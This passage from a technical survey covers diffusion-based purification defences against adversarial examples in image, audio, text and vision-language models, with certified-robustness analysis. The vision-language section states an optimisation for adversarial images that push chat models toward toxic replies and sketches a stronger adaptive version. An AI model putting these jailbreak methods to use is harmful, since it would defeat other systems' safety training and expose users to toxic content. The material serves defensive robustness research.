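Denoising in a single step returns the posterior mean, which is blurry, whereas each run of the random reverse process returns a sharp image. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore runs the reverse process 40 times on every noisy copy, classifies all 40 results and takes a vote. It then certifies the whole procedure by randomised smoothing.

DensePure's experiments fit this explanation. More denoising steps raised certified accuracy with the vote but lowered it without the vote. The benefit levelled off at about 40 runs. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and radius 0.75, DensePure's gain over one-step denoising was 13 points with a WideResNet and about 9 with a transformer, which copes better with denoised images.

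On ImageNet, DensePure certified 77.8% of images at radius 0.5, 67.0% at 1.0 and 25.8% at 3.0. Xiao and colleagues' rerun of the one-step method gave 74.0%, 59.8% and 19.0%. The average gain over five radii was about 7 points. DensePure needs 400 runs of the diffusion network per noisy copy, since each of the 40 reverse runs takes ten steps. With 10,000 copies, certifying one image would take four million runs.

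Xiao and colleagues also analyse an ideal purifier that returns the most probable clean image. They show that the inputs it labels correctly form a union of convex regions, which may extend much further than the ball around a single image. But finding the largest ball inside that union is generally intractable, and DensePure's certified accuracies come from the ordinary smoothing theorem instead.

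### Sharp images in a single step

In *Consistency Purification*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to get a sharp image without the repeated runs. They used a consistency model, a network trained to produce in one step the image that deterministic denoising would end with. In the two-image example, it sends every positive value to $+1$, whereas ordinary one-step denoising turns 0.1 into 0.38. A classifier that separates the classes at 0 gives both outputs the same label. The sharper output helps only if the classifier handles unnatural images badly, as real classifiers often do.

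Consistency models are trained to generate images, and this training doesn't ensure that the output shows the same object as the input. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned theirs to minimise the LPIPS distance between denoised and clean images. Fine-tuning on squared error instead gave no clear gain.

The following CIFAR-10 results all use a ViT-B/16 classifier:

| System | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
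|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, Carlini and colleagues | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| One step, classifier fine-tuned, Carlini and colleagues | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| One step, rerun by Xiao and colleagues | 73.8% | 56.2% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| One step, rerun by Li and colleagues | 73.6% | 55.6% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Consistency Purification | 77.2% | 59.8% | 42.8% | 33.2% |
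| Consistency Purification, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 62.4% | 43.8% | 35.4% |

Both reruns of the one-step method fall below the original figures, by as much as 7 points at radius 0.5. The two teams that did the reruns share several members, so the reruns aren't independent. Li and colleagues used 500 test images and 10,000 noisy copies of each, while Carlini and colleagues used the whole test set and 100,000 copies of each image. When the original figures are used instead of the reruns, DensePure's advantage at radius 0.5 shrinks from 8.4 points to 1.6, and fine-tuned Consistency Purification's advantage disappears.

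Fine-tuning the classifier is a simpler way to get much of the same benefit. In Li and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning only the classifier gave 63.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, fine-tuning only the consistency model gave 62.4%, and doing both gave 64.8%. Their method is still attractive when the defender cannot retrain the classifier, and it needs only one run of the network per copy. The largest images they tested it on were 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images, and they used only 100 of those. At radius 0.25, it raised certified accuracy from 15% to 21%.

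### How large the radii are

An $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels or 1,000 values by 8. Most attacks on purifiers use an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The longest perturbation within such a budget changes all $d$ values by $\epsilon$ and has Euclidean length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} = 1.74$. An $\ell_2$ certificate covers every perturbation in the budget only if its radius exceeds that length. No other calculation from the same vote probabilities can certify a perturbation outside the $\ell_2$ ball, because Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any such perturbation, some classifier with those probabilities would change its label.

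The CIFAR-10 results fall well short of a radius of 1.74. Carlini and colleagues report radii only up to 1.0, where their best system certifies 36.4% of images. Salman and colleagues report 13% at radius 1.5, and certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. With $\sigma = 0.25$, certifying a radius of 1.74 at 99.9% confidence would take more than four trillion noisy copies of an image, all with the same label. With $\sigma = 1$, only about 96% of copies would need the same label, but at that noise level the one-step system with an off-the-shelf transformer labels only 49.5% of clean images correctly.

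A radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 guarantees robustness to changes of up to 2.3 brightness levels per pixel value. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, the same radius covers only a third of a level. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 needs a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which should allow larger radii. But with 10,000 copies, a radius of 6.1 requires $\sigma$ to be at least 1.9, and none of these systems used a $\sigma$ above 1.

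### Computing cost and newer methods

Without a diffusion model, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. With a diffusion model, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images takes two weeks at each noise level. Predicting a label without a certificate is much faster. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a vote of 100 copies, though the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

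*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. For $\ell_1$ perturbations of size 3 on CIFAR-10, it reports 76.1% certified accuracy, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These figures aren't comparable with the $\ell_2$ results above. Because networks are not linear, such a certificate is as strong as Cohen and colleagues' only if it accounts for the approximation error.

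*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists extensions of smoothing to general $\ell_p$ norms and to geometric transformations. These extensions need their own certificates, and Gaussian noise remains the natural choice for $\ell_2$.

The standard theorem also doesn't cover guided purifiers such as GDMP, because it requires the denoiser to use only the noisy copy, while guidance uses the original input at every step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) proposes a certificate for guided denoising based on differential privacy, a theory that limits how much an output can reveal about its input. The paper also acknowledges that smoothing still certifies robustness only to small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

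### Changes outside the radius

Kassis and colleagues leave certified purifiers out of their tests for similar reasons. They object that certification takes too much computation and that its bounds don't cover imperceptible changes larger than the certified radius. The second objection is correct. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value is hard to see but lies outside the radii achieved on CIFAR-10, and shifting the whole picture slightly can produce a change with a very large Euclidean length.

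The objection limits what a certificate covers but doesn't weaken the guarantee inside the radius. Better gradients cut DiffPure's measured accuracy by more than 20 points, but a stronger attack cannot lower a correctly computed certified accuracy, apart from the certificate's stated error probability. A better proof can only raise it. The guarantee is already substantial at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, where one-step denoising with a WideResNet-28-10 certifies 55.7% of CIFAR-10 images, while Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack left DiffPure with 70.0% accuracy using the same type of classifier. The two systems differ in noise level and voting, so the true robustness of each could lie outside the range between these figures. A smoothed system may still be robust beyond the certified radius, but only attacks can test it there.

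## Purifiers for speech, text and vision-language models

DiffPure needs only a diffusion model of clean inputs, so researchers soon tried the same idea on other kinds of data. The method needs few changes for speech, because a recording is a list of numbers to which one can add Gaussian noise. It needs a different kind of noise for text, because words are discrete. For vision-language models, the purifier still works on an image, but the attacker wants harmful text instead of a wrong label. The designers of these purifiers mostly tested them with weaker attacks than later teams used on DiffPure.

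### Three steps of noise on a waveform

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, built AudioPure to protect classifiers of spoken commands. They tested it mainly on one-second recordings of the digits zero to nine. AudioPure adds noise to the raw waveform and removes it with DiffWave, a published diffusion model for audio. It then converts the result to a spectrogram, which shows the sound's energy by time and frequency, for a neural network to classify.

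The defence adds noise for only three of DiffWave's 200 steps, so purifying and classifying a recording takes about one second on a consumer graphics processor.

Wu and colleagues had to adjust the random denoising, because DiffPure's version left audible noise in the output. A denoising step $n$ can add fresh noise with variance $\beta_n$ or with the smaller variance

$$\tilde\beta_n = \frac{1-\alpha_{n-1}}{1-\alpha_n}\,\beta_n,$$

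where $\alpha_n$ is the value of $\alpha$ after $n$ steps. The choice hardly matters for images, but DiffWave was trained with the smaller variance. The short process probably makes the difference worse. Suppose $\beta_n$ rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, as in a spectrogram model that Wu and colleagues trained for comparison. The smaller variance is then 98% of the larger at step 100, but only half of it at step 3 and a third at step 2.

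The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.002 or an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.253, on waveforms with values between $-1$ and 1. A one-second recording has 16,000 values, so changing each by 0.002 produces a perturbation of length 0.253. The $\ell_2$ budget therefore permits everything that the $\ell_\infty$ budget does, unlike the usual budgets for CIFAR-10. Accuracies under 100 steps of PGD, and under an $\ell_\infty$ attack that only queries the system, were:

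| Defence | Clean | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, $\ell_2$ | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Diffusion on the waveform (AudioPure) | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| Diffusion on the spectrogram | 99% | 71% | 49% | – |

Purifying the spectrogram as an image instead worked much worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram retains too little of the original information. However, with only ten attack steps at the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the spectrogram version scored higher, at 92% compared with 89%.

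They also tried a denoiser trained on a fixed set of adversarial recordings, much as HGD was trained on adversarial images. Its accuracy was 1% under 70 steps of PGD. Recomputing the attacks during training raised this to 41%.

### Were the gradients good enough?

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure against an attacker who knew about the purifier and attacked it together with the classifier. However, the attack computed gradients with the adjoint method, which had made DiffPure look far more robust than it was. Wu and colleagues describe their gradients as accurate and found that averaging over more random draws barely changed the result, but averaging cannot correct an error that every draw shares.

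The adjoint method is unreliable for AudioPure even though purification takes only three steps, because each step is large. Under the linear noise schedule above, if clean recordings hardly vary in some direction, an ideal denoiser removes half of any difference in that direction in the first step, two thirds of the rest in the second and all that remains in the third. A solver running backwards from the purified recording cannot recover the lost difference, so it computes derivatives at the wrong waveforms.

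The query attack gives another reason for doubt. PGD was 21 points stronger than the query attack against the adversarially trained classifier, but only two points stronger against AudioPure. An attacker with full knowledge should have a clear advantage, especially since random purification makes a query attack's estimates noisier.

The noise doesn't hide the perturbation either. Under the same schedule, three steps add noise with a standard deviation of 0.024 to each value, which is 12 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget. But a full perturbation shifts the waveform as a whole by about ten standard deviations, the same as for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. An attack with exact gradients should take little compute, since ordinary backpropagation through three steps probably fits in memory. The 84% is best treated as provisional unless such an attack confirms it.

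Wu and colleagues also certified a version with much stronger noise, $\sigma=0.5$, and one-step denoising. It labelled 45% of recordings correctly without an attack, and its certified accuracy was 40% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25 and 35% at 0.5. A radius of 0.5 covers both budgets in the table, whereas the certified radii for CIFAR-10 fell well short of the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. The guarantee applies only to this version, not to AudioPure with three steps.

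### Images that make a chat model produce harmful text

An attacker can alter an image so that a vision-language model responds to it with harmful text. If $F$ is the chat model, $x$ the image and $T$ the text prompt, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F(x+\delta,\,T),\; T_{\text{target}}\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far the model's output is from a harmful target text. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, used DiffPure against such images. They paired the images with 1,200 prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, and counted a success when an automatic scorer rated a reply above 0.5 on any of its measures of toxicity.

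For MiniGPT-4, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the success rates were:

| Image | Without purification | After DiffPure, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8% | – |
| Clean with Gaussian noise | 44.1% | 44.3% |
| Attacked, $\epsilon=16/255$ | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| Attacked, $\epsilon=32/255$ | 59.4% | 45.5% |
| Attacked, $\epsilon=64/255$ | 67.2% | 44.5% |

The rate for all the purified images was near 45%, about the same as for a clean image with random noise of standard deviation 30/255. DiffPure seems to have removed what was specific to the attack but left enough disturbance to make the model less safe. Classifier tests had no comparable problem, since a classifier usually still labels a slightly noisy picture of a cat correctly. Running DiffPure for longer helped only with the smallest budget, where 100 steps lowered the rate to 37.6%.

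Wang and colleagues suggest that noise makes a chat model less safe because the models rarely saw noisy images in training. This is simpler than their mathematical argument, which implies the opposite effect. They argue that noise can increase the distance between the output and a harmful target, but that would make the output safer.

They describe the leftover disturbance as Gaussian-like, based on a histogram of its pixel values. Their test accepts a kurtosis (a measure of tail heaviness) of up to 6, which is the value for a Laplace distribution. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 and much lighter tails. A histogram also ignores how the values are arranged across the image. The rank-matching function that Liu and colleagues used to retrain diffusion models gives a perturbation Gaussian values while keeping much of its pattern, so an adversarial perturbation can pass a histogram test. The similar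 success rates are better evidence that the leftover disturbance acts like noise.

The remedy was to teach the chat model to cope with noise. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 6,500 instructions, of which 2,000 concerned safety, and added Gaussian noise to 70% of the training images. This took about three hours on one A100 processor. The combination of purifier and fine-tuned model is called DiffPure-VLM. Its success rates for attacks at $\epsilon=32/255$, again with 50 steps of purification, were:

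| Fine-tuned model | Clean image | Clean with noise | Attacked | Attacked, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 34.5% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 43.6% | 42.3% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 16.5% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Both parts were necessary. Fine-tuning MiniGPT-4 without purification only reduced the attack's success rate from 59.4% to 53.7%, and purification without fine-tuning reduced it to 45.5%. Together they reduced it to 13.6%, slightly below the rate for clean images. Much of that improvement comes from the safety instructions, which had already lowered the rate for clean images from 34.8% to 16.0%.

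Fine-tuning lowered InternVL2's score by 3.7 points on a test of general helpfulness with clean images, but did not lower MiniGPT-4's. Wang and colleagues ran this test on clean and noisy images but not on purified ones, so the effect of purification on helpfulness is unclear. Purification might, for instance, make small print in a picture harder to read.

### An attacker who ignored the purifier

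The attacker's objective contains the chat model $F$ but no purifier, so this was a zero-knowledge attack. As ADP showed for image classifiers, a purifier can do well against such attacks but much worse against adaptive ones.

The attacks may also have been poorly optimised. Against the fine-tuned InternVL2 without purification, the attack success rate fell from 72.5% at $\epsilon=16/255$ to 57.3% at 64/255. The larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the best attack within it cannot succeed less often.

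DiffPure-VLM also adds little noise for such large perturbations. It uses 50 diffusion steps against changes of up to 64/255, whereas Nie and colleagues used 150 on ImageNet against changes of 4/255. On the diffusion model's scale from $-1$ to 1, 50 steps add noise with a standard deviation of 0.17. An attacker with a budget of 32/255 can change each pixel value by 0.25 on that scale, which is more than the typical noise.

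An adaptive attack would backpropagate through the denoising steps and the chat model together, with checkpointing to save memory. This would be slow, but one adversarial image can serve for many prompts, so the attacker would have to run the attack only once.

### Masking words and refilling them

Attacks on text classifiers replace words with synonyms or misspell them. TextFooler, a common attack, first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's probabilities change. It then replaces the most influential words one by one until the label changes. The attack needs no gradients, but it needs informative probabilities.

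Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, replaced Gaussian noise with missing words. Their purifier works as follows.

1. Make 11 copies of the text and mask a random 30% of the words in each.
2. Fill the gaps with a language model trained to predict missing words.
3. Classify every copy and combine the results.

Masking removes the attacker's substituted word from about 30% of the copies, and the language model probably replaces it with a more typical word. Masking other words also changes the context the attacker relied on.

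Gietz and Kalita tried three ways of combining the results, with the same purifier each time. On 1,000 news articles that a classifier had to sort by topic, accuracies under attack were:

| Output of the system | DeepWordBug (misspellings) | TextFooler, 12 synonyms per word | TextFooler, 50 synonyms per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.1% | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| Average probabilities | 68.9% | 63.9% | 53.5% |
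| Share of votes for each label | 79.2% | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| Winning label only | 87.8% | 85.8% | 84.0% |

The difference between the last two rows cannot be real robustness. Ties aside, both systems choose the same label from the same 11 votes, so any text that fools one fools the other equally often. The second system only hides the vote count, so TextFooler can't detect when deleting a word changes the vote from 9–2 to 8–3. This is the text equivalent of gradient masking, and the 84.0% should be read as at most 69.3%. An attacker with a copy of the purifier could run it privately to get the vote count. Gietz and Kalita call for attacks that can deal with majority votes.

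Gietz and Kalita also adapt a certificate from earlier work on random masking. A changed word is certain to have no effect only on copies in which it is masked. If a share $m$ of the words is masked, the theorem can therefore guarantee the right label on at most a share $m$ of the copies after one change, and about $m^2$ after two. The certificate requires this guarantee for more than half of the copies, so it cannot cover even one changed word at the 30% masking rate used in the attacks. They report a median certificate of one word at masking rates from 10% to 50%, and two words at 60% and 70%, but by this argument all of these figures are one word too high.

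### Diffusion on hidden representations

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, kept Gaussian noise but applied it after the language model BERT had turned the text into numbers. Let $h$ be the output of BERT's last layer. DiffuseDef makes ten noisy copies,

$$h_i = \sqrt{\alpha_1}\,h + \sqrt{1-\alpha_1}\;n_i,$$

where $n_i$ is standard normal noise and $\alpha_1 = 0.9999$. A small diffusion network then denoises each copy in five steps, and the classifier labels the average. The system adds one step of noise but removes five, so the network treats part of the original representation as noise too. Only the small network has to run on all ten copies, which takes about 40% less computation than ten passes through the whole of BERT.

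On the same news task, DiffuseDef raised an adversarially trained BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 54.7% to 84.5%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Denoising a single copy gave 64.2%, and averaging without denoising gave 57.1%, so most of the gain requires both denoising and averaging.

Li and colleagues found that deleting a word now changed the classifier's output less, which makes influential words harder to find. They also found that adversarial texts ended up closer to the clean ones, but the average distance fell only from 12.5 to 10.7. That drop is small compared with the 30-point gain, so part of the gain may come from disrupting TextFooler's search.

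Two white-box attacks were stronger. T-PGD, a version of PGD for text, reduced DiffuseDef's accuracy to 59.4% on news articles and 50.3% on film reviews. SemAttack reduced it to 68.1% and 28.2%. The purifier still helped, since the adversarially trained BERT without DiffuseDef scored between 3.4% and 58.2% in these four tests. These tests are closer to those on image purifiers than any used on MaskPure, and they show that 84.5% was too high an estimate of robustness. Li and colleagues warn that attackers may still design attacks specifically for DiffuseDef.

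Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, suggest that text researchers could borrow methods from attacks on images, including backpropagation through purifiers in segments. This suits DiffuseDef, whose noise and denoising steps are differentiable. The attacker would average gradients over many draws of the noise, use them to choose word substitutions, and test the finished text with fresh noise. MaskPure's refilling step chooses discrete words, so a search is more practical. The attacker could use TextFooler to rank words by their effect on the average probability over hundreds of random maskings, then submit the altered text to the version of MaskPure that returns only a label.

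## What purification does to an image: distance, compression, randomness and model quality

At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has almost 0% robust accuracy, while the same classifier behind DiffPure keeps about 44% to 48%. Measurements show that the purified image is not close to the clean one. This contradicts part of the usual explanation, which is that the purifier removes the perturbation and approximately restores the clean image. Researchers disagree about what should replace that explanation.

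### Purified images end up farther from the original

Liu and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 and purified them with a DDPM, using 100 steps of noise. The attack moved the images a mean $\ell_2$ distance of 1.08 from the clean ones. Noising raised the distance to 9.0, and denoising reduced it only to 3.6. Structural similarity to the clean image fell from 0.97 to 0.80. On ImageNet, with 150 steps and a budget of 4/255, the distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7.

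The attack has little to do with this. Uniform random noise within the same budget led to almost the same final distance, 3.60 compared with 3.65 for PGD. Purification reduced the distance only for much larger disturbances, such as random noise of length 4.0, which ended at 3.8. (The paper labels that noise 16/255, but its length matches 32/255.)

Even a perfect purifier would move the image. If the score is exact and the noised image came from a clean one, the output is a random draw from the posterior. The clean image $x$ is another draw from the same posterior, so the output $\hat x$ satisfies

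$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x - x\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x - \mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t]\big\|^2 .$$

The output is therefore typically $\sqrt2$ times as far from the clean image as the blurred posterior mean is. Much of the distance of 3.6 probably comes from detail that the noise erased and the diffusion model replaced with its own.

Such a change can be harmless. A displacement of length 3.6 in a random direction typically moves a CIFAR-10 image only 0.065 along any given direction, whereas Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations with a mean length of 0.30, in carefully chosen directions, to fool an undefended classifier. The guided denoiser HGD also produced outputs that were farther from the clean images than its inputs were. The measurements show that purification doesn't restore the original pixels, but not whether it removes the part of the perturbation that misleads the classifier.

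Making the attacked images look more natural as a group is not enough either. Liu and Wei measured FID, the distance between the distributions of purified and clean images. With the ordinary DDPM, FID fell from 0.245 to 0.139 as they increased the noise level from 10 to 150 steps, and robustness rose. They also tested a "reverse-only" purifier, which skips the initial noising and denoises the input as if it were already noised. Between 20 and 150 steps, its FID worsened from 0.150 to 0.201, yet its accuracy against an attacker who knew all the random draws rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

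Similarity of content was no better a guide to robustness. It was measured with the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Light purification with the DDPM brought attacked images closer to the clean ones by this measure, but purification for 100 or 150 steps moved them farther away, even though robustness was higher.

### Giving the attacker the random draws

Liu and colleagues suspected that purifiers resist attacks mainly because attackers cannot predict the noise. To test this, they gave the attacker some or all of the random values that the purifier would use in the final evaluation. An attacker who knows every value can treat the purifier as a deterministic function and compute its exact gradient without averaging over random draws.

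They used a DDPM purifier with 100 steps, a WideResNet-28-10 and PGD with 20 steps on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. Clean accuracy was 85.9%. Robust accuracy depended on what the attacker knew:

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| The noise added before denoising | 45.4% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| All of it | 16.8% |

Knowing only the initial noise hardly helped the attacker when the denoising steps were also random. With deterministic denoising, the initial noise is the only random element, and the purifier lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. Liu and colleagues concluded that purifiers rely mainly on randomness to evade the most effective attack directions and can be weak at removing perturbations.

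The experiment is a useful diagnosis, but it doesn't represent an ordinary attack. An attacker could know the draws if the system used a predictable random seed, but not if it drew fresh, secret noise for each input. With secret noise, one perturbation must work against draws that the attacker hasn't seen. With known noise, the attacker can make a different perturbation for every draw. This is always at least as easy:

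$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_\delta \mathbf 1\{g(f_r(x+\delta))=y\}\Big] \;\le\; \min_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\mathbf 1\{g(f_r(x+\delta))=y\}\Big].$$

The left side is true robust accuracy when the attacker knows the random draws, and the right side is the same measure for a single purification with secret draws. The two can differ even if every attack is perfect, because different draws may require different perturbations. The fall from 47.3% to 16.8% therefore includes both the benefit of keeping the noise secret and any failure of the ordinary attack to find the best perturbation.

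### How much comes from misdirected gradients

Liu and Wei ran a similar test and split robust accuracy into two parts, which they call bona fide robustness and the randomness residual. The first is the accuracy that remains when the attack and the evaluation use the same fixed random draws. The second is the rest, which they attribute to gradient masking, because averaging over draws gives the attacker a direction that differs from the best one for the draw used in the evaluation.

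On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, the DDPM purifier had 71.9% accuracy under PGD without averaging over random draws, 59.3% with averaging over 15 draws, and 23.7% with fixed draws. On 200 ImageNet images at 4/255, fixing the draws reduced accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%. The paper concludes that most of the previously reported robustness came from the residual.

The split defines the residual as whatever the ordinary attack leaves over, so its size depends on how good that attack was. The ordinary attack in this study was weak. Its perturbations with averaging had a mean length of 1.19, compared with 1.00 for random noise and 1.74 for a perturbation that uses the full budget at every pixel value. Such short perturbations suggest that the steps were too small or that the gradient kept changing sign.

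The unexplained residual is much smaller under stronger attacks. Du and colleagues reduced a DDPM purifier with nearly the same clean accuracy to 40.2% accuracy under attack, and Liu and colleagues reduced theirs to 41.0% with 200 attack steps and 20 draws per step. Subtracting Liu and Wei's fixed-draw accuracy of 23.7% from these figures leaves about 17 points instead of 48, and subtracting the other study's 16.8% leaves about 24. Both estimates are provisional, because longer attacks might lower the fixed-draw accuracies too.

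The two teams also disagree with the usual view of averaging. Liu and Wei call it a transfer attack, because it optimises a perturbation against many random draws and tests it on a different one. Their evidence is the correlation of 0.17 given in the discussion of EOT. Perturbations optimised for two different fixed draws had a correlation, or cosine similarity, of only 0.08.

But a value near 0.17 is roughly what one should expect even without masking. Suppose the best perturbations for different draws all have the same length and a pairwise similarity of 0.082. The average of 15 of them then has a similarity of 0.22 with the best perturbation for a new draw, and the average of a very large number has a similarity of only $\sqrt{0.082} = 0.29$. An attacker with perfect gradients would therefore still score low on this measure, because no single direction can be close to the best perturbation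 for every draw.

To explain why alignment matters, Liu and Wei model the adversarial region around an image as a cap on a sphere. In this model, a perturbation succeeds if its component along one vulnerable direction exceeds a threshold. On an ordinary classifier without a purifier, accuracy did drop sharply as they rotated random perturbations towards the adversarial direction. For the purifier, better-aligned attacks also left a smaller residual. However, all the realistic attacks had similarities below about 0.2. They also did more damage than artificial perturbations with the same alignment, so alignment with one direction is only part of the explanation.

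Liu and colleagues tested a case between secret and known noise, in which the attacker knew that the purifier would use one of 128 sets of draws, but not which one. A single gradient step averaged over all 128 sets raised the loss less than a step computed for one known set. They take this as evidence that no single direction works for all draws. The result fits the low similarity between draws, but a single step is too weak a test to rule out such a direction.

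Voting gives better evidence that secret noise isn't the only source of robustness. When Du and colleagues averaged the class scores of 50 purifications, their DDPM system kept 35.3% robust accuracy, well above the 16.8% and 23.7% for a single fixed draw. It did so even though its output hardly varied, which left the attacker little to guess. Averaging over noise can make the classifier's response smoother, and this benefit doesn't depend on keeping the noise secret.

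Liu and colleagues suggest making purifiers more robust by increasing the variance of the attacker's gradients. In a preliminary test, extra random steps during denoising raised robust accuracy and slightly lowered clean accuracy. If the extra noise only makes the gradient harder to estimate, an attacker can compensate by averaging over more draws. The gain lasts only if different draws need different perturbations, or if the average over draws becomes smoother.

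### Small differences shrink when the noise is fixed

To separate a purifier's effect from that of its randomness, Liu and Wei made many slightly different copies of a clean image by adding uniform noise. The copies were about 1.00 from their centre. Purifying them all with the same random draws reduced this distance to 0.24, while using different draws for each copy increased it to 3.28. The purifier pulls the copies closer together, but it also moves them a long way in a direction that depends on the draws.

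They measure this effect by the compression rate,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{\|f_r(x+u)-f_r(x)\|}{\|u\|}\right],$$

where $u$ is small random noise and $r$ is fixed. A rate of 0.25 means that purification shrinks a random change to a quarter of its length. The rates and the robust accuracies with fixed draws on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 were:

| Purifier | Measure | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
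|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Compression rate | 0.552 | 0.420 | 0.299 | 0.231 | 0.201 |
| DDPM | Robust accuracy | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
| Reverse-only | Compression rate | 0.461 | 0.355 | 0.248 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| Reverse-only | Robust accuracy | 0.6% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 34.9% | 43.0% |
| Deterministic | Compression rate | 0.641 | 0.499 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.241 |
| Deterministic | Robust accuracy | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 10.9% | 15.6% |

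All three purifiers fall close to a single S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near zero until the rate drops to about 0.3, then rises steeply.

The curve comes from how well the classifier resists small perturbations. At a rate of 0.231, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to about 1.8/255 by the time it reaches the classifier. If the classifier resists perturbations of that size on 26% of purified images, the whole system should have about 26% robust accuracy. Liu and Wei measured the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier on each image and used these values to predict robust accuracy at 100 steps. They predicted 26.0% for the DDPM (measured 23.7%), 40.9% for the reverse-only purifier (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% for deterministic denoising (measured 10.9%).

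Nearly all the compression happens during denoising. With fixed noise, the forward process only shifts the image and shrinks differences by about 5% at 100 steps. The reverse-only purifier compressed more than the full one and had slightly higher clean accuracy, 87.2% compared with 85.5%. Adding noise at the start is evidently unnecessary for compression, although it may still help against an attacker who doesn't know the random noise drawn.

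Random denoising was more robust than deterministic denoising even though the attacker knew every draw, so unpredictability can't be its only advantage. This fits the earlier Gaussian example, in which deterministic denoising left more of the perturbation in place.

The prediction seems less accurate on ImageNet. For a DDPM with a compression rate of 0.147 at 4/255, Liu and Wei predict 42.2% robust accuracy with fixed draws and leave the test to future work. This looks too high, because BPDA, a weak attack on diffusion purifiers, had already reduced their ImageNet purifier's robust accuracy to 29.5%. The two runs may have used slightly different settings, however, since their clean accuracies were 73.6% and 68.5%.

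### Why an average rate can mislead

The compression rate is an average over random directions, but an attacker can choose the most useful one. Liu and Wei find that purification mainly shrinks changes in directions where natural images hardly vary, and largely preserves changes in the others. In one of their simulations, images vary strongly in only 40 of 3,072 directions. A purifier that removed all changes outside those 40 directions and kept all changes within them would have a compression rate of $\sqrt{40/3072} = 0.11$, which looks excellent, but it would remove none of an attack confined to those 40 directions.

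An ideal denoiser can also magnify changes. Differentiating Tweedie's formula a second time gives its matrix of derivatives for an input with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$J_f(\tilde x) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid \tilde x]}{\sigma^2}.$$

The denoiser shrinks changes to the noisy image in directions where that image leaves little uncertainty about the clean one. It magnifies them in directions where the clean image's remaining variance is greater than the noise variance.

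The example with two clean images, $-1$ and $+1$, shows both effects. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the ideal denoiser is $\tanh(4\tilde x)$, whose slope is $4\,(1-\tanh^2(4\tilde x))$:

| Noisy input | Denoised value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| 0.33 | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The denoiser shrinks differences near the clean images and magnifies them in the region between them, where an attack has to move the image to change its class. A single direction in which differences are magnified hardly affects an average over thousands of directions. If a purifier multiplied changes by 0.1 in 3,071 directions and by 4 in one other, its compression rate for random noise would be only 0.12.

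Contraction near the data doesn't always make the system harder to attack. Suppose a classifier's boundary is at 0, halfway between the two classes. The denoised value has the same sign as the input, so an attacker who starts from $+1$ must move the input by 1 with or without the denoiser.

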